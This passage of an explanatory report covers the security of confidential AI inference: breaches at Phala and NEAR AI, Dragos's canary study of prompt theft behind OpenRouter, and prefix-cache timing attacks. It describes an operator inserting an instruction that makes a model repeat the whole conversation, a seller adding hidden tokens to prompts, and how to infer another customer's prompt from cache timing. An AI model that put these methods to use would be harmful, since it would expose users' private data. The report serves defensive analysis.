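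Privasys, another affected vendor, made this change on 4 September 2026. The Confidential Computing Consortium's prototype was archived in July, and the draft standard was withdrawn the next day. In their September draft, Sardar and colleagues still considered both Contrast and Meta's system vulnerable.

*Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a fix for services already in use. A program called TLSLatch proves that the server's half of the connection secret came from inside the TEE and blocks outgoing data until the check succeeds. Gu, Chen and colleagues report that it has low overhead and works without changes to the application.

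Van Lare (2026), in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, argues that one way of connecting attestation to a network session has failed, while the hardware's root of trust is intact. He works for Anjuna, which sells an alternative, but he is right about where the flaw lies. Developers can fix it in software, but nobody can fix DDRop that way on the TDX servers already in use. Sardar and colleagues go further and call attested TLS one of the weakest links in confidential computing, partly because TEE.fail and WireTap have no CVE and other hardware attacks have lower severity scores. TEE.fail and WireTap lack scores only because the hardware makers consider physical attacks out of scope, so this comparison is unreliable.

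### Would the proposed remedies work?

Checking freshness would address the cause of Battering RAM and DDRop. One method keeps a counter for each block of memory and increments it with every write. An attacker could also replay old counters, so the chip needs a second set to protect the first, and so on up to a final counter inside the chip.

If each block of counters protects eight blocks below it, 128 megabytes of memory in 64-byte blocks needs seven levels. One terabyte needs 12 levels, and the counters take up about 14% as much space as the data. A single read could require up to 12 more reads, although the chip can avoid many of them by keeping recently used counters in its cache. The delay could be serious for a model server that constantly moves large amounts of data.

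Intel already sells a cheaper, partial defense, a cryptographic integrity mode on fifth-generation Xeon and some Xeon 6 processors that detects data written under a different key. Intel recommends it against attacks like Battering RAM. It would stop DDRop's attack on another customer's debug setting, but De Meulemeester and colleagues could still forge the measurement of their own virtual machine, because the old data they left in place was written under the right key.

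Another approach is to prove where a server is, or at least who owns it. Intel suggests that owners show which machines they control by identifying the certificates they hold. *TEE Anchor* (2026) similarly has a server prove that it belongs to an organisation whose premises are safe from physical attack. The clinic could then reject a report signed with a key stolen from an unknown host. But it would have to trust the organisation not to tamper with its own servers, and confidential computing was supposed to make that trust unnecessary.

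*PRA-TLS* (2026) checks only that the report comes from the same machine as the TEE the app is talking to. The program that produces the report encrypts the app's random number with a key that only a TEE on the same machine can derive. Decryption fails if an attacker fetches the report from another machine, but the check doesn't detect an interposer in the TEE's own machine.

Apple's hardware ledger wouldn't reveal an interposer in a registered server either, but a forged report would still have to get past Apple's second root of trust.

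The remaining option is to make servers harder to open or alter without detection, as Apple does with sealed cases and tamper switches on its nodes. *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* (Amir, 2026) reported in November that AMD was building physical protection into the back of its Versal Gen 2 chips. Those are programmable chips, separate from the server processors that run SEV-SNP, and protecting a chip's silicon would not stop someone from fitting an interposer to the memory beside it.

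## Phala and NEAR AI: confidential inference as a commercial service

In November 2026, attackers broke into Phala and NEAR AI, two companies that sell confidential inference, without the physical access to a data centre that an interposer attack requires. Phala had left a live server in a mode that bypassed its protections. At NEAR AI, the TEE worked as designed, but the attacker was able to run code inside it.

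### What the customer buys

Both companies run openly published models on Intel TDX processors and Nvidia GPUs in confidential mode. Developers already using OpenAI's API can switch to Phala by changing an address and a key. *Private Inference*, Phala's sales page, lists the company's own version of GLM 5.3, a Chinese open model, at $1.40 per million input tokens and $4.40 per million output tokens. It also promises no logs "by construction", meaning that the software keeps none, regardless of what staff want.

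*Formally Verified ZDR AI Inference* (Kang, 2026) points out that ordinary zero-data-retention (ZDR) promises state a policy but give users no evidence that the software enforces it. Phala and NEAR AI publish their code and let customers use attestation to check that the servers are running it. If that code doesn't store prompts and nothing else can access them, the provider is keeping its promise.

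Phala also supplies a signed receipt for every answer. The receipt contains a hash of the answer, and the customer can check the signature against a fresh attestation. A clinic could keep these receipts as a record of which system processed its letters, without keeping the letters.

Many people use these services through another company. The browser maker Brave runs some of its Leo assistant's chats on NEAR AI's servers. Venice, an AI service that advertises privacy, resells models hosted by NEAR AI and Phala. Phala also forwards some requests to other confidential inference providers, including NEAR AI.

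### From source code to attestation

The evidence for a no-logs promise comes from a series of linked steps, and an auditor looks for any point where the operator could change what runs, or what it can reach, without the change appearing in the attestation. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes how the provider publishes its source code, builds it into an image (a package ready to run) and publishes the image's fingerprint. The customer's app compares this fingerprint with the measurement in the attestation before it sends an encrypted prompt. Inside the TEE, a proxy decrypts the prompt and passes it to the model server. Public logs record the attestations and code changes, so an auditor can later work out what was running on a given day.

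The chain breaks if the measurement leaves something out. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) gives an example from Meta's service. When a virtual machine starts, it reads tables that describe the available hardware, and Meta's measurement didn't cover them. A malicious hypervisor could have supplied tables describing a fake device with access to protected memory, then read messages or keys while the attestation remained valid. Meta's startup program now checks the tables' signatures.

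A Phala customer's app can confirm that a server runs an approved release only if the customer has given the app a list of approved fingerprints to compare against. Without that list, the app can verify that it has reached a genuine TEE, but not that the TEE is running the published software.

The public registry *Is private inference real yet?* draws on Miller's audit guides and tests providers' attestations every day. In May 2026, it found a similar gap at NEAR AI, whose gateway had no list of approved software for the model servers behind it and so would accept any up-to-date Intel TEE. The registry also found that a checking program from Phala read statements from Intel and Nvidia without verifying their signatures. The registry's own tests used that program and so had the same fault.

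A customer can close some of these gaps by checking more strictly. Hermes, an open-source client, stored its own list of approved software for NEAR AI's models and compared the name of the model it received with the one it had requested. On 5 May it detected that NEAR AI had answered a request for DeepSeek-V3.1 with a Qwen model.

### Phala's bypassed server

The registry's most serious finding about Phala in May was that every model Phala hosted for a gateway called RedPill ran on a development version of the operating system, which let the operator log in remotely as an administrator. The chain wasn't broken. The script that set up the login was part of the measurement, so the attestation correctly identified a system that its operator could log in to. The registry concluded that no check by customers could fix this, but Phala could have fixed it by switching to the production version.

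Phala had a breach within a month of that finding, though in a different product. Phala Cloud rents out confidential virtual machines, and Phala's *Security incident notice* (2026) reports that an attacker used a flaw in its management interface to add a startup script to some other customers' machines. According to Phala, the script copied those customers' secrets to a server the attacker controlled. The earliest confirmed activity was at 22:26 UTC on 31 May, and Phala fixed the flaw a little over 17 hours later.

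The company stressed that the TEEs and the attestation chain were not compromised, and that machines using its blockchain-based key service were unaffected. But the attacker still stole customers' secrets, because Phala's own management system, which was outside the TEE, instructed the protected machines to run the attacker's script.

The November breach also began outside the TEE. Miller, citing Phala's incident report, writes that the attacker got in through the company's monitoring dashboard. The TEE is meant to keep prompts from the rest of the provider's systems, so breaking into a dashboard shouldn't expose any, but the server was running in a developer bypass mode. Miller thinks the TEE would have stopped the attack if Phala had used it properly.

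Steve Phillips, an open-source developer, had already reported that some of Phala's production traffic passed through software left in a development bypass mode. Miller calls those problems similar to the November one, which doesn't establish that Phala ignored a report of the same fault. The login that the registry found in May could also be a separate problem. Still, outsiders had twice found development settings on systems that served paying customers.

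Developers have good reasons for such modes, since a server that nobody can inspect is hard to repair. Apple accepted that difficulty and left administrator logins out of its nodes. Phala's design kept such a mode available, so its privacy promise depended on someone remembering to turn it off.

OpenRouter removed three providers that month, after researchers planted fake secrets in prompts and watched for anyone using them. OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) doesn't name the three, but it links to Phala's preliminary incident report, and Miller says Phala was apparently one of them.

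The removal was a severe penalty because Phala depended on OpenRouter for most of its traffic. OpenRouter had sent it between 40 and 75 billion tokens a day for a month before 11 November, and sent none after that date. The counter on Phala's own sales page shows the same drop, with 41.6 billion tokens from OpenRouter on 25 October in the French version, *Inférence privée*, and 648,000 on 11 November in the English version.

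The attestation was of little direct use to these customers. With a gateway in between, the person who wrote the prompt has no encrypted connection to Phala's TEE and can't check what is at the other end. At best, the gateway can check on behalf of all its customers.

### NEAR AI's flaw inside the TEE

NEAR AI served models inside its TEE with SGLang, an open-source program that also has administrative functions, one of which could be made to run code. SGLang's developers intended these functions to be protected by a password, but Miller found in the published configuration files that NEAR AI had never set one. The company relied instead on its own proxy program to keep outside requests away from these functions. The proxy had a flaw, and between 6 and 8 November an attacker got a request past it and ran malicious code on an inference server.

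According to NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (9 November 2026), the attacker moved from the inference server to a system that supported Private Chat, which NEAR AI had earlier marked for retirement. The attacker downloaded the names and email addresses of about 100 users there, along with some users' plan and balance information. The attacker also took chat histories, settings and logs from 18 AI agents on an older system that didn't use TEEs. Two other customers had access keys exposed in logs.

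All the confirmed losses of personal data therefore came from systems with no hardware protection. NEAR AI says only that the attacker could have observed the confidential requests that the server was processing on 8 November. It may never be possible to say more, because a download often leaves a trace on the system it came from, but a program reading memory it already has access to may leave none.

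A customer who checked the server's attestation that day would very likely have found nothing wrong. The measurement covers the software loaded at startup, and code that an attacker inserts later doesn't change it. NEAR AI explained that confidential computing protects data from the operator and the host, but not from a flaw in the software running inside the protected environment.

NEAR AI replaced its credentials, installed a fix on all its inference servers and reported the flaw to SGLang's developers. It told users who hadn't heard from it that they didn't need to do anything. But according to The Hacker News' *SGLang RCE Exploit Breaches NEAR AI, Steals Data From 18 Agents* (2026), it didn't say whether it had contacted the people whose requests passed through the server. It also didn't name the affected versions of SGLang, which other companies running the program would have wanted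 to know.

Brave's users were in a similar position. Brave had said in October that its Leo assistant ran chats with one model, GLM 5.3 Flash, in a TEE at NEAR AI. The Hacker News found no statement on whether the attacker's server had handled any of those chats. The configuration file that Miller cites as evidence of the missing password is for GLM 5.3 Flash. It shows that the model's servers lacked the same safeguard, but not that the attacker reached one of them.

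### What the volunteers caught and missed

Companies that sell privacy through open code depend on someone reviewing that code. Miller knows of only one professional audit of the software behind these services, a 2025 review of dstack by the security firm zkSecurity. Phala and NEAR AI both build on dstack, which starts confidential virtual machines and handles their keys. The review included the service that answers requests for keys and attestations, the disk encryption tool, and the files used to build the operating system. SGLang and NEAR AI's proxy, where the November attacker got in, are separate from dstack. Miller also found no provider that pays, as Apple does, for reports of flaws in its private inference software.

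Volunteers and small companies do most of the rest. The most thorough may be teemoon, which makes an Android app for NEAR AI and has published a review of every image NEAR AI has released since July, dozens in all. In August, teemoon noted that SGLang's administrative functions had no password, and in September it added that only the proxy protected them from outside access. NEAR AI still hadn't set a password when the attacker arrived in November.

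But teemoon didn't notice that one of the functions could run code, or that the proxy could let a request through. It said it "recorded the open door and missed both" of the steps the attacker used. A missing password behind a working proxy looks like a minor weakness, and a reviewer checking dozens of images will see many of those. Only someone who connected the three faults would have treated the missing password as an emergency.

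In May the registry had given NEAR AI a good rating, Stage 1, when used with a strict client, partly because NEAR AI recorded every change to its software's fingerprint on a public blockchain. Phala's models got Stage 0 because of the administrator login. The ratings were a reasonable measure of whether the operator could secretly change or enter the system, but they didn't cover the chance that the published software had a vulnerability.

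The flaw in Venice's encryption shows how long a weakness can survive in code that people are actively reading. Venice offers what it calls end-to-end encryption. The user's app encrypts a prompt so that only the TEE at NEAR AI or Phala can read it, and Venice's servers pass it along. The TEE also encrypts its answer, which requires the app's public key. In the format Venice uses, which NEAR AI designed, the app sends this key alongside the encrypted prompt rather than inside it.

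Venice's server rewrites this part of every request. An insider, or anyone who broke into the server, could replace the user's key with their own, and the TEE would then encrypt the answer for them. A researcher who goes by KTibow reported this in November, adding that Venice or Phala could insert an instruction to repeat the whole conversation, so the answer would contain the prompts too.

If the clinic had sent its letter this way, nobody could have read it on its way to the TEE, and the attestation would have been genuine. But the summary could have come back encrypted with a stranger's key, and so could the letter if the extra instruction had been added. The relay attacks on attested connections also involve a genuine TEE and a wrong key, but in those the attacker sits between the app and the server, whereas Venice is a company the user has chosen to deal with. Moving the return key inside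 the encrypted message would stop anyone on the way from swapping it.

Four volunteer reviews of the same code since March had missed the problem. Miller acknowledges writing one of them. Juraj Bednar, who had built a program for encrypting Venice requests on the user's computer, wrote two others. If each review had independently had a 50% chance of finding the flaw, the chance of all four missing it would have been 1 in 16. More likely, the reviewers were checking the same things, mainly the attestation, which was in order.

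The automatic tests missed the same problem. Of the 22 models in the registry's table, only GLM-5 as sold by Venice passed every required check. Several others failed only because a server timed out or no longer offered the model, so the results are weak evidence of how safe those models were. The results do show that a service could pass all the tests while its operator could read the answers.

### What attestation adds when nobody has read all the code

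Attestation still has some value to these customers. Outsiders could find the missing password, the development images and the unchecked signatures because the providers publish their software and let anyone see which version is running. At a provider with an ordinary ZDR contract, those faults could have existed for years, and outsiders would have had no way to look for them. After a breach, investigators can also use the public history to trace when a fault first appeared and which servers had it.

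Attestation therefore makes it possible to disprove a false no-logs promise, which is a real improvement, but customers can be confident in the promise only to the extent that capable people have tried to disprove it. The review also has to be ongoing, because dozens of new images in about four months means that somebody has to approve a new fingerprint every few days. If an app approves fingerprints automatically, its users are trusting the provider again, but if it waits for a proper review, it may stop working whenever the provider updates its servers, even when the update fixes a flaw.

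Attackers can read the same code, and they need to find only one way in. Miller describes the autumn's incidents as part of a wave of AI-assisted exploits and research aimed at inference providers. A volunteer who reviews images in the evenings is unlikely to keep up with that, and a company that makes money from verifiable privacy probably shouldn't rely on volunteers to verify it.

Kang proposes formal verification, which would replace some of this reading with a mathematical proof that the software retains nothing. The Orange Book's highest class also required a proof, but only of the design. A proof about retention would have to cover both the model server and the programs around it, and it would not stop the provider's partner from swapping a return key.

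### Speed, price and scale

Phala estimates that running inside a TEE adds 5–15% overhead compared with an unprotected server. This is the vendor's own figure, but it isn't far from the slowdown of less than 7% that Jianwei Zhu and colleagues measured in 2024 for most queries on Nvidia's Hopper GPUs. If the protection raised Phala's costs by 15% and the company passed the full increase on to customers, it would account for about 57 cents of the $4.40 price of a million output tokens. A 5% increase would account for about 21 cents.

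Checking the attestation also takes time. The registry recorded between 2 and 5.6 seconds for the four NEAR AI models it could reach, but 37 and 66 seconds for two models from another provider, Chutes. An app can avoid repeating the check for each prompt by reusing a key it has already verified. None of these figures includes the cost of having experts review the software, which may well be the larger expense for a small provider.

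Confidential inference is not widely used, despite this small penalty. Miller estimates that providers using TEEs carry at most 0.5%, or about 125 billion, of the roughly 25 trillion tokens that OpenRouter handles each day. Phala's share before its removal was between 0.16% and 0.3%. The estimate leaves out customers who connect directly, such as Brave, so the whole market is somewhat larger. One of the three providers removed used TEEs, which is more than their share of traffic would predict, but three removals are too few to show that TEE providers are less careful than others.

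The services already have buyers, unlike Digital's security kernel, which never went on sale. They may grow a great deal if the largest AI companies adopt the method. OpenAI published a white paper on private inference and later said, in November, that it was testing it. Cohere's Model Vault Encrypted is already on sale. The design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic is meant to satisfy the model's owner as well as its users.

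Phala and NEAR AI mostly serve models that anyone can download, so they lose little by publishing the software around them. A company with a secret model may also want to keep its serving software secret, since that software can reveal how the model works. It could still publish fingerprints of the software, which customers could check against its servers. But people like teemoon and KTibow would have no code to read, so customers would have to rely on whichever auditors the company allowed to see it.

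## OpenRouter: zero data retention across many providers

Phala and NEAR AI could inspect and repair their own servers after the November breaches. A gateway such as OpenRouter instead makes promises about servers that other companies run, and it normally can't see what those companies do with a prompt. OpenRouter forwards requests to more than 80 providers and lets customers restrict a request to endpoints with zero data retention (ZDR). In November 2026 the security company Dragos reported that intruders had stolen prompts from at least three AI hosting companies, including prompts marked ZDR. OpenRouter then removed 125 endpoints from its ZDR list.

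### How OpenRouter picks a provider

A developer who has connected an app to OpenRouter can switch between models from Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek and many others without building a new connection for each. *OpenRouter and AI supply chain (in)security* (Rašić, 2026) puts the total at more than 600 models. Anyone can download an open model, so several companies often host the same one, and OpenRouter has to choose among them. Customers can tell it to prefer the cheapest, fastest or best-quality host.

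Other settings rule out providers on privacy grounds. The privacy site anoni.net describes three of them in *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026):

| Setting | What OpenRouter excludes |
|---|---|
| Training switched off in the account | Providers that train on prompts, but not those that keep them for other reasons |
| `provider.data_collection` set to `deny` (the default is `allow`) | Providers that may store prompts |
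| `provider.zdr` set to `true` | Every endpoint without ZDR status |

If ten providers host the model the clinic's app uses and six have ZDR status, the last setting sends the patient's letter to one of those six. The clinic may pay a little more, because the cheapest host could be among the other four.

The ZDR setting selects providers by their stated policy, but has no effect on a provider's disks, logs or staff once a request arrives. Rašić calls the flag "sort of a wish, not a hard rule", which fairly describes what happens at the provider, although OpenRouter can apply the flag strictly when it chooses where to send a request. Apple's phones go further by encrypting requests only for servers that can prove which software they are running.

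### Two million baited prompts

From July to November 2026, HD Moore's team at Dragos planted canary tokens, unique fake secrets that raise an alarm when someone uses them, in about two million prompts to AI services. Moore, who is Dragos's chief research officer and created the security-testing program Metasploit, described the work in *Three breaches, endless leaks* (2026). The tokens were web links, server names, passwords and keys to empty AWS accounts. Each token went out in only one request, so if someone later tried to use it, Dragos could look up where that request had gone.

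An alarm is good evidence that somebody read the prompt, or at least ran a program over it, but some alarms are stronger evidence than others. Security software opens web links to check them for malware, and a model with a search tool may open one to answer a question. Neither has a legitimate reason to log in with a customer's AWS key. Timing also matters, because a provider can open a link within seconds without storing anything, but if it opens the link three days later, somebody has kept it.

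Dragos can't tell from a single alarm which company on a route leaked the prompt, but could narrow it down by comparing routes. If the same visitor opens the links whenever prompts go to one lab's models, regardless of the gateway, the gateways are unlikely to be the source.

The absence of alarms is harder to interpret. If thieves steal 1% of the requests sent to a provider and try 10% of the secrets they find, each baited prompt has a 0.01 × 0.10 = 0.001 chance of raising an alarm. A tester who sends 5,000 baited prompts should get five alarms on average, and the chance of getting none is 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. Getting none would therefore be strong evidence against theft on that scale. But if the thieves try only 1% of the secrets, the average drops to half an alarm and the chance of getting none rises to about 61%.

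This calculation treats each theft as independent, but a real intruder may take everything for a short time and then stop. A thief who copies all of a provider's traffic for seven hours a month also gets about 1% of it. A tester who sent all 5,000 prompts within one hour would probably miss the theft. If the tester spread them over the month, the thief would get about 50, and the chance that the thief would try none of those secrets would be 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%.

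Even a well-planned test can miss a theft. A thief who waits six months before trying a key will not set off an alarm during a one-month study. A thief who wanted the medical details in the clinic's letter might never set one off, because using them doesn't require logging in anywhere.

### Intruders at three providers

Dragos found intruders at three hosting companies, none of which knew until Dragos told them. The earliest break-in was in mid-July. Dragos did not name the companies, and it sent its bait to widely used AI services in general, so its findings don't all concern OpenRouter.

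According to The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026), the largest breach took place during a few short periods in late October. The intruder copied every request that Dragos sent to one provider in those periods, along with a couple of hundred AWS keys. The provider had rejected some of those requests before they reached a model, which suggests that the intruder copied traffic as it entered the provider's systems.

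The intruder tried some keys within hours, listed the accounts' stored files, searched for more credentials and attempted to add new users to keep access. In total, the intruder made tens of thousands of calls to AWS with the stolen keys. Secrets from a second provider turned up on the same rented server, so the same attacker had apparently broken into two of the three companies. On 1 November, the attacker began using ARTEX, an AI-driven penetration-testing tool, but only to confirm that keys already stolen still worked.

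The providers were handling real customers' requests at the same time, and Dragos concluded that the attackers had almost certainly copied those requests too (Constantin, 2026, *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*).

In the other two breaches, some of the stolen requests were marked ZDR. Moore said that "a privacy flag doesn't help when the attacker is already inside". This is true of an intruder who copies requests as they arrive, so even a provider that stored nothing could have lost every prompt it received in those weeks. ZDR does protect prompts sent before the intruder got in, if the provider has actually deleted them.

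Rašić argues that the affair was not a security breach and that the system worked as designed, except that some providers broke their promises. This doesn't fit the three break-ins, where the providers were victims too. It better describes the cases where companies chose to store, forward or read prompts.

### Prompts that providers kept

Together AI, a large hosting company, published a notice on 21 November, two days after Dragos's report, summarised in *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* (Faisal, 2026). During routine software testing, Together had collected samples of customers' prompts to three open models, mostly on four days in June and July, and kept them in a private online repository. An AI coding agent working on one of Together's public projects put a credential for that repository into the published code. An automatic scan detected the credential and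 Together withdrew it, but somebody had already used it to download the samples.

The intruder searched the samples for credentials and tested whether they worked. Five of the tested credentials were Dragos's canaries. Together's dates would fit the earliest of the three breaches, although Dragos hasn't confirmed a match. If Together's incident is one of the three, Together detected the exposed credential but not the theft that followed.

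Together said it had authorisation to collect the samples and understood that the intruder's copies had been deleted. It hired outside investigators and began checking all proposed code changes for credentials. It also made ZDR the default for new accounts and advised customers with sensitive data to switch it on. The new default addresses the cause better than the code checks, because the leaked credential would not have harmed customers if the repository had held no prompts.

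In the most widespread leak in the study, which involved no intruder, a Chinese AI lab's systems opened the secret links in more than half of the baited prompts sent to its models between July and October. For prompts marked "no data collection" or ZDR, the share was about two-thirds. The same systems opened links from prompts that Dragos had sent to American hosting companies that resell the lab's models. A customer who chose an American host to keep data out of China could therefore have sent it there anyway.

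Dragos didn't name the lab in its report, but OpenRouter emailed users of models from MiniMax, a Chinese developer, to warn them that a third party might have read their prompts and answers. 송 (2026) reports in *OpenRouter, 미니맥스 프롬프트를 제3자가 읽은 정황에 ZDR 표시 뗐다*, on the Korean news site Wikitree, that somebody opened the test links 40 to 130 hours after the requests. Reuters later reported that Dragos had identified MiniMax as the company that exposed users' data, according to The News International's *MiniMax data exposure warning* (2026).

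MiniMax explained on 24 November that its security monitoring system had extracted web addresses from some forwarded requests, including ones marked ZDR, stored them in security logs and automatically visited some of them. The company said it had recorded only web and network addresses and, apart from the visits themselves, had found no sign of prompts or answers reaching third parties. It deleted the stored web addresses and switched off the mechanism on the forwarding routes it had confirmed.

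This is a plausible account of how a security measure could unintentionally break a privacy promise. But it also amounts to an admission that MiniMax stored part of some ZDR prompts, and that part can be sensitive. For example, many file-sharing services create links that let anyone who has them open a private document.

Two of Dragos's observations are harder to explain. A program on another cloud tried to copy private code repositories mentioned in the prompts, but only for the Chinese lab's models. And 24 days after Dragos sent a prompt containing a secret link, somebody posted the link in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app. Within two minutes, three computers and three phones in Beijing and Shanghai had opened it.

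The Hacker News reports that whoever posted that link was reading a stored copy of the full prompt, since Dragos had disclosed only the link's first eight characters. A log of extracted web addresses, such as the one MiniMax described, would also have supplied the missing characters. Either way, somebody had kept material from the prompt for more than three weeks.

Atlas Cloud, which resells MiniMax's models, was more cautious than MiniMax and told customers to treat any secret they had sent to three of those models as exposed and replace it. American companies also kept links. One large provider was still visiting a secret link more than two months after Dragos sent it in a single request to the provider's search service. A search service has good reason to open a link once, but it doesn't need to keep it for two months.

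### Sellers who read the prompts

On some online marketplaces, small sellers compete to run AI requests, and the one with the lowest price gets the work. Dragos found sellers who offered models cheaply, switched on request logging and read the requests. The marketplace sent them the prompts, so they didn't need to break into anything.

These sellers appeared to be individuals on home internet connections. One, using a Mac in France, took passwords from two prompts and tried by hand to log in to Dragos's test servers. The seller then tried several AWS keys from the same computer. McDaniel (2026) concludes in *Dragos Canary Study* that no person was involved when thieves tested the stolen secrets, but the seller in France is a clear exception. McDaniel works for GitGuardian, which sells software that blocks secrets before they enter a prompt.

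Dragos had sent at least one of the keys tried in France through a different router, which was passing some of its traffic to the marketplace without telling customers. The router's operator has since told Dragos that it stopped doing this. Dragos did not name the router or the marketplace, and did not link the marketplace to OpenRouter.

Dragos traced about 2,000 routes from customer to model and found several hundred systems that it couldn't identify. One seller added about 1,000 hidden tokens to every prompt. If the clinic's letter and instructions came to 500 tokens, the model would receive about 1,500, and the hidden text could change the summary.

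*Dragos* (Cornelißen, 2026), a German account of the affair, reports that Novita, a hosting company that OpenRouter uses, admitted sending some requests for MiniMax models on to MiniMax's official service and blamed a routing error. Outsiders might have read or stored those requests. Novita didn't say when this happened, so its customers can't easily work out which of their prompts went to MiniMax.

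### How price and forwarding weakened the promise

Customers can compare prices before sending a request, but they can't see what data a provider keeps. A dishonest provider that profits from stored prompts can charge less than an honest one, and a marketplace that always picks the lowest price will then send the dishonest provider more requests. Stolen keys are another reason for suspiciously low prices, according to Cornelißen. Dragos found that some of the cheap capacity on reseller marketplaces ran on such keys, so somebody else was paying for the computing time.

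The evidence for this effect comes from the marketplace and may not apply to OpenRouter's established providers. Nothing Dragos published suggests that low prices led to the three break-ins. Together's leak came from stored test data and a software agent's mistake, and MiniMax blamed its own security system. Price pressure may have led some of these companies to spend less on security, but the published findings don't show it.

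Forwarding undermined the ZDR promise more directly. McDaniel points out that privacy flags bound only the first company to receive a request. A provider could delete its own copy immediately and still pass the prompt to another company that stored it. Customers who relied on the ZDR list couldn't have known about the second company. OpenRouter might not have known either, because its encrypted connection ends at the provider and it can't tell from its own traffic where a prompt goes next.

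Chinese law gives these customers little protection. Since 2023, it has barred providers of generative AI services in China from unlawfully keeping or sharing records that identify a user, but *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* explains that this rule covers only services offered to the public in mainland China.

A large pool of providers also adds risk, because the customer has to trust all of them. If one of 20 ZDR endpoints secretly keeps prompts and a gateway spreads requests evenly among them, an app that sends 100 requests has a 99.4% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰) of reaching the bad one at least once. Picking one endpoint at random and staying with it would cut that chance to 5%, though a bad choice would expose all 100 prompts. Rašić and Dragos both advise customers to choose the providers themselves. Customers who do this should be able to do better than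 a random pick, but they give up some of the automatic switching that makes a gateway attractive.

Dragos also recommends testing whether a privacy setting changes where requests go. It considers a direct account with the company that runs the model the least exposed way to use a cloud service, although that company can still suffer a breach or share data. Running an open model in-house avoids outside providers, but Dragos thinks that for most teams this makes sense only for their most sensitive work. The cheapest complete machine on its list costs $6,950.

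### OpenRouter's response

OpenRouter removed three providers and notified all potentially affected customers. It said on 22 November that the findings showed no breach of its own systems. Some of the 125 endpoints that lost ZDR status belonged to providers that Dragos had flagged, and others lost it as a precaution, so 125 is not the number of broken promises. The announcement links to the notices from Together, Novita and Phala.

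Cornelißen notes that neither OpenRouter nor Dragos had said whether the removed providers were the same three that suffered break-ins. OpenRouter still hadn't named the removed providers by 1 December, so customers of other gateways may be using them without knowing about the problem. Browser makers, by contrast, publicly name any certificate authority they stop trusting, so other software makers can stop trusting it too.

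OpenRouter plans to run canary tests continuously, check network paths for forwarding to third parties and require "appropriate assurances and validation" before it restores any endpoint's ZDR status. Cost shouldn't prevent the canary tests, since sending 5,000 prompts to each of the 125 endpoints would cost about $710 per round. That estimate assumes 500 tokens per prompt, 100 tokens per answer and the prices Phala lists for its version of GLM 5.3.

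Continuous tests would have a good chance of catching a thief who tries keys within hours, or a system that opens most of the links it receives. They could also shorten a breach like the one that began in July, if OpenRouter acted on the first alarm. Honest providers would have a reason to look for forgotten logs and forwarding rules, since they could lose their ZDR status and much of their traffic if they failed a test.

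A dishonest provider that has logged in to a few empty AWS accounts may recognise the bait and leave similar keys alone. To keep its tests from standing out, OpenRouter would need to vary the secrets, mix them into realistic requests and send them from accounts that look like ordinary customers' accounts.

The planned path checks are meant to find hidden forwarding even when nobody uses the bait. Tracing a route can be easier than finding out who runs each part of it, as Dragos's several hundred unidentified systems suggest. OpenRouter could require providers to disclose every company they forward to and remove any provider that hides one, but it would still depend on what providers disclosed wherever its own checks failed.

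None of these measures would reliably detect a provider that stores ZDR prompts on its own servers and uses them only to train its next model, because it would not need to forward a prompt, open a link or try a key.

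## Shared caches: what one customer can learn about another

By planting secrets, Dragos caught people who had obtained a copy of a prompt. A customer without a copy can still test a guess about another customer's prompt by sending the guess to the same model and timing the answer. The prefix cache makes this possible, and providers keep it because it saves a lot of time and money.

### What the cache saves

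Before a language model writes anything, it processes the whole prompt. For each token it computes two lists of numbers, a key and a value, which it uses when it processes later tokens. These numbers depend only on that token and the ones before it, so two prompts with the same first 4,000 tokens produce the same keys and values for all 4,000. A server can store them in a KV cache instead of computing them again. Changing the first word changes the keys and values of every token after it, so the server can reuse them only when a new prompt starts with the same tokens.

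Suppose the clinic's app puts 4,000 tokens of standing instructions in front of a 500-token letter. In *Where the Savings Go*, Sun and Xiao (2026) measured about 300 milliseconds to process 4,096 tokens on one Nvidia L40S GPU running a small model. At that speed, the whole prompt takes about 330 milliseconds, but only about 37 if the instructions are already in the cache, so the first token of the answer arrives about 290 milliseconds sooner. According to OpenAI's *Prompt Caching 201*, caching can reduce the wait for the first token by up to 80%.

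Providers pass some of the savings on to customers. OpenAI's *Prompt Caching in the API* (2024) announced a 50% discount on reused tokens, and by November 2026 it had reached 95% on some models. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* lists Claude Fable 5.2's prices per million tokens as $8 for ordinary input, $10 for writing to the five-minute cache, and $0.20 for reading from it. If the clinic sends ten letters, each within five minutes of the last, its instructions cost 32 cents without the cache. With the cache, they cost 4 cents for the first letter and 0.08 cents for each of the other nine, or about 4.7 cents in total.

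*Governing the KV Cache* (2026) explains how serving software finds a match. It cuts the prompt into blocks and gives each one a label

*h*₀ = *H*(block 0), *h*ⱼ = *H*(*h*ⱼ₋₁, block *j*)

where *H* is a hash function. Each label depends on the text of its own block and every earlier one, and on nothing else. Unless the provider adds something to the formula, a customer who sends the clinic's opening text gets a hit on the clinic's cache entry.

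### Telling a hit from a miss

Suppose an attacker wants to know whether anyone is using a particular opening text. The first token takes 200 milliseconds on average when the text is in the cache (a hit) and 500 when it isn't (a miss). Network delays and other customers' requests add noise with a standard deviation of 200 milliseconds. The attacker can measure both averages beforehand by sending random text to produce misses and repeating their own text to produce hits.

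The natural rule is to count any time under 350 milliseconds as a cache hit. With one measurement, this rule is wrong 23% of the time. Averaging *n* measurements divides the noise by √*n*, so the error falls to 6.7% with four measurements and 0.13% with 16.

The attacker can't simply repeat the measurement right away, because the first attempt puts the text in the cache and a second would hit the attacker's own entry. Instead, the attacker can wait until that entry should have expired. If the cache keeps text for five minutes after its last use and the attacker tries every six minutes, a hit means somebody else sent the text in between. Sixteen measurements would take an hour and a half, and the clinic would have to keep sending the text throughout.

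A cache hit doesn't identify the sender, and most prompt openings reveal nothing worth knowing. The risk is greater when the attacker can guess nearly all of a prompt. If the clinic's app always uses the same wording and fills in a name and a diagnosis, an attacker who knows the wording and the name could test each likely diagnosis in turn.

### The audit of 17 providers

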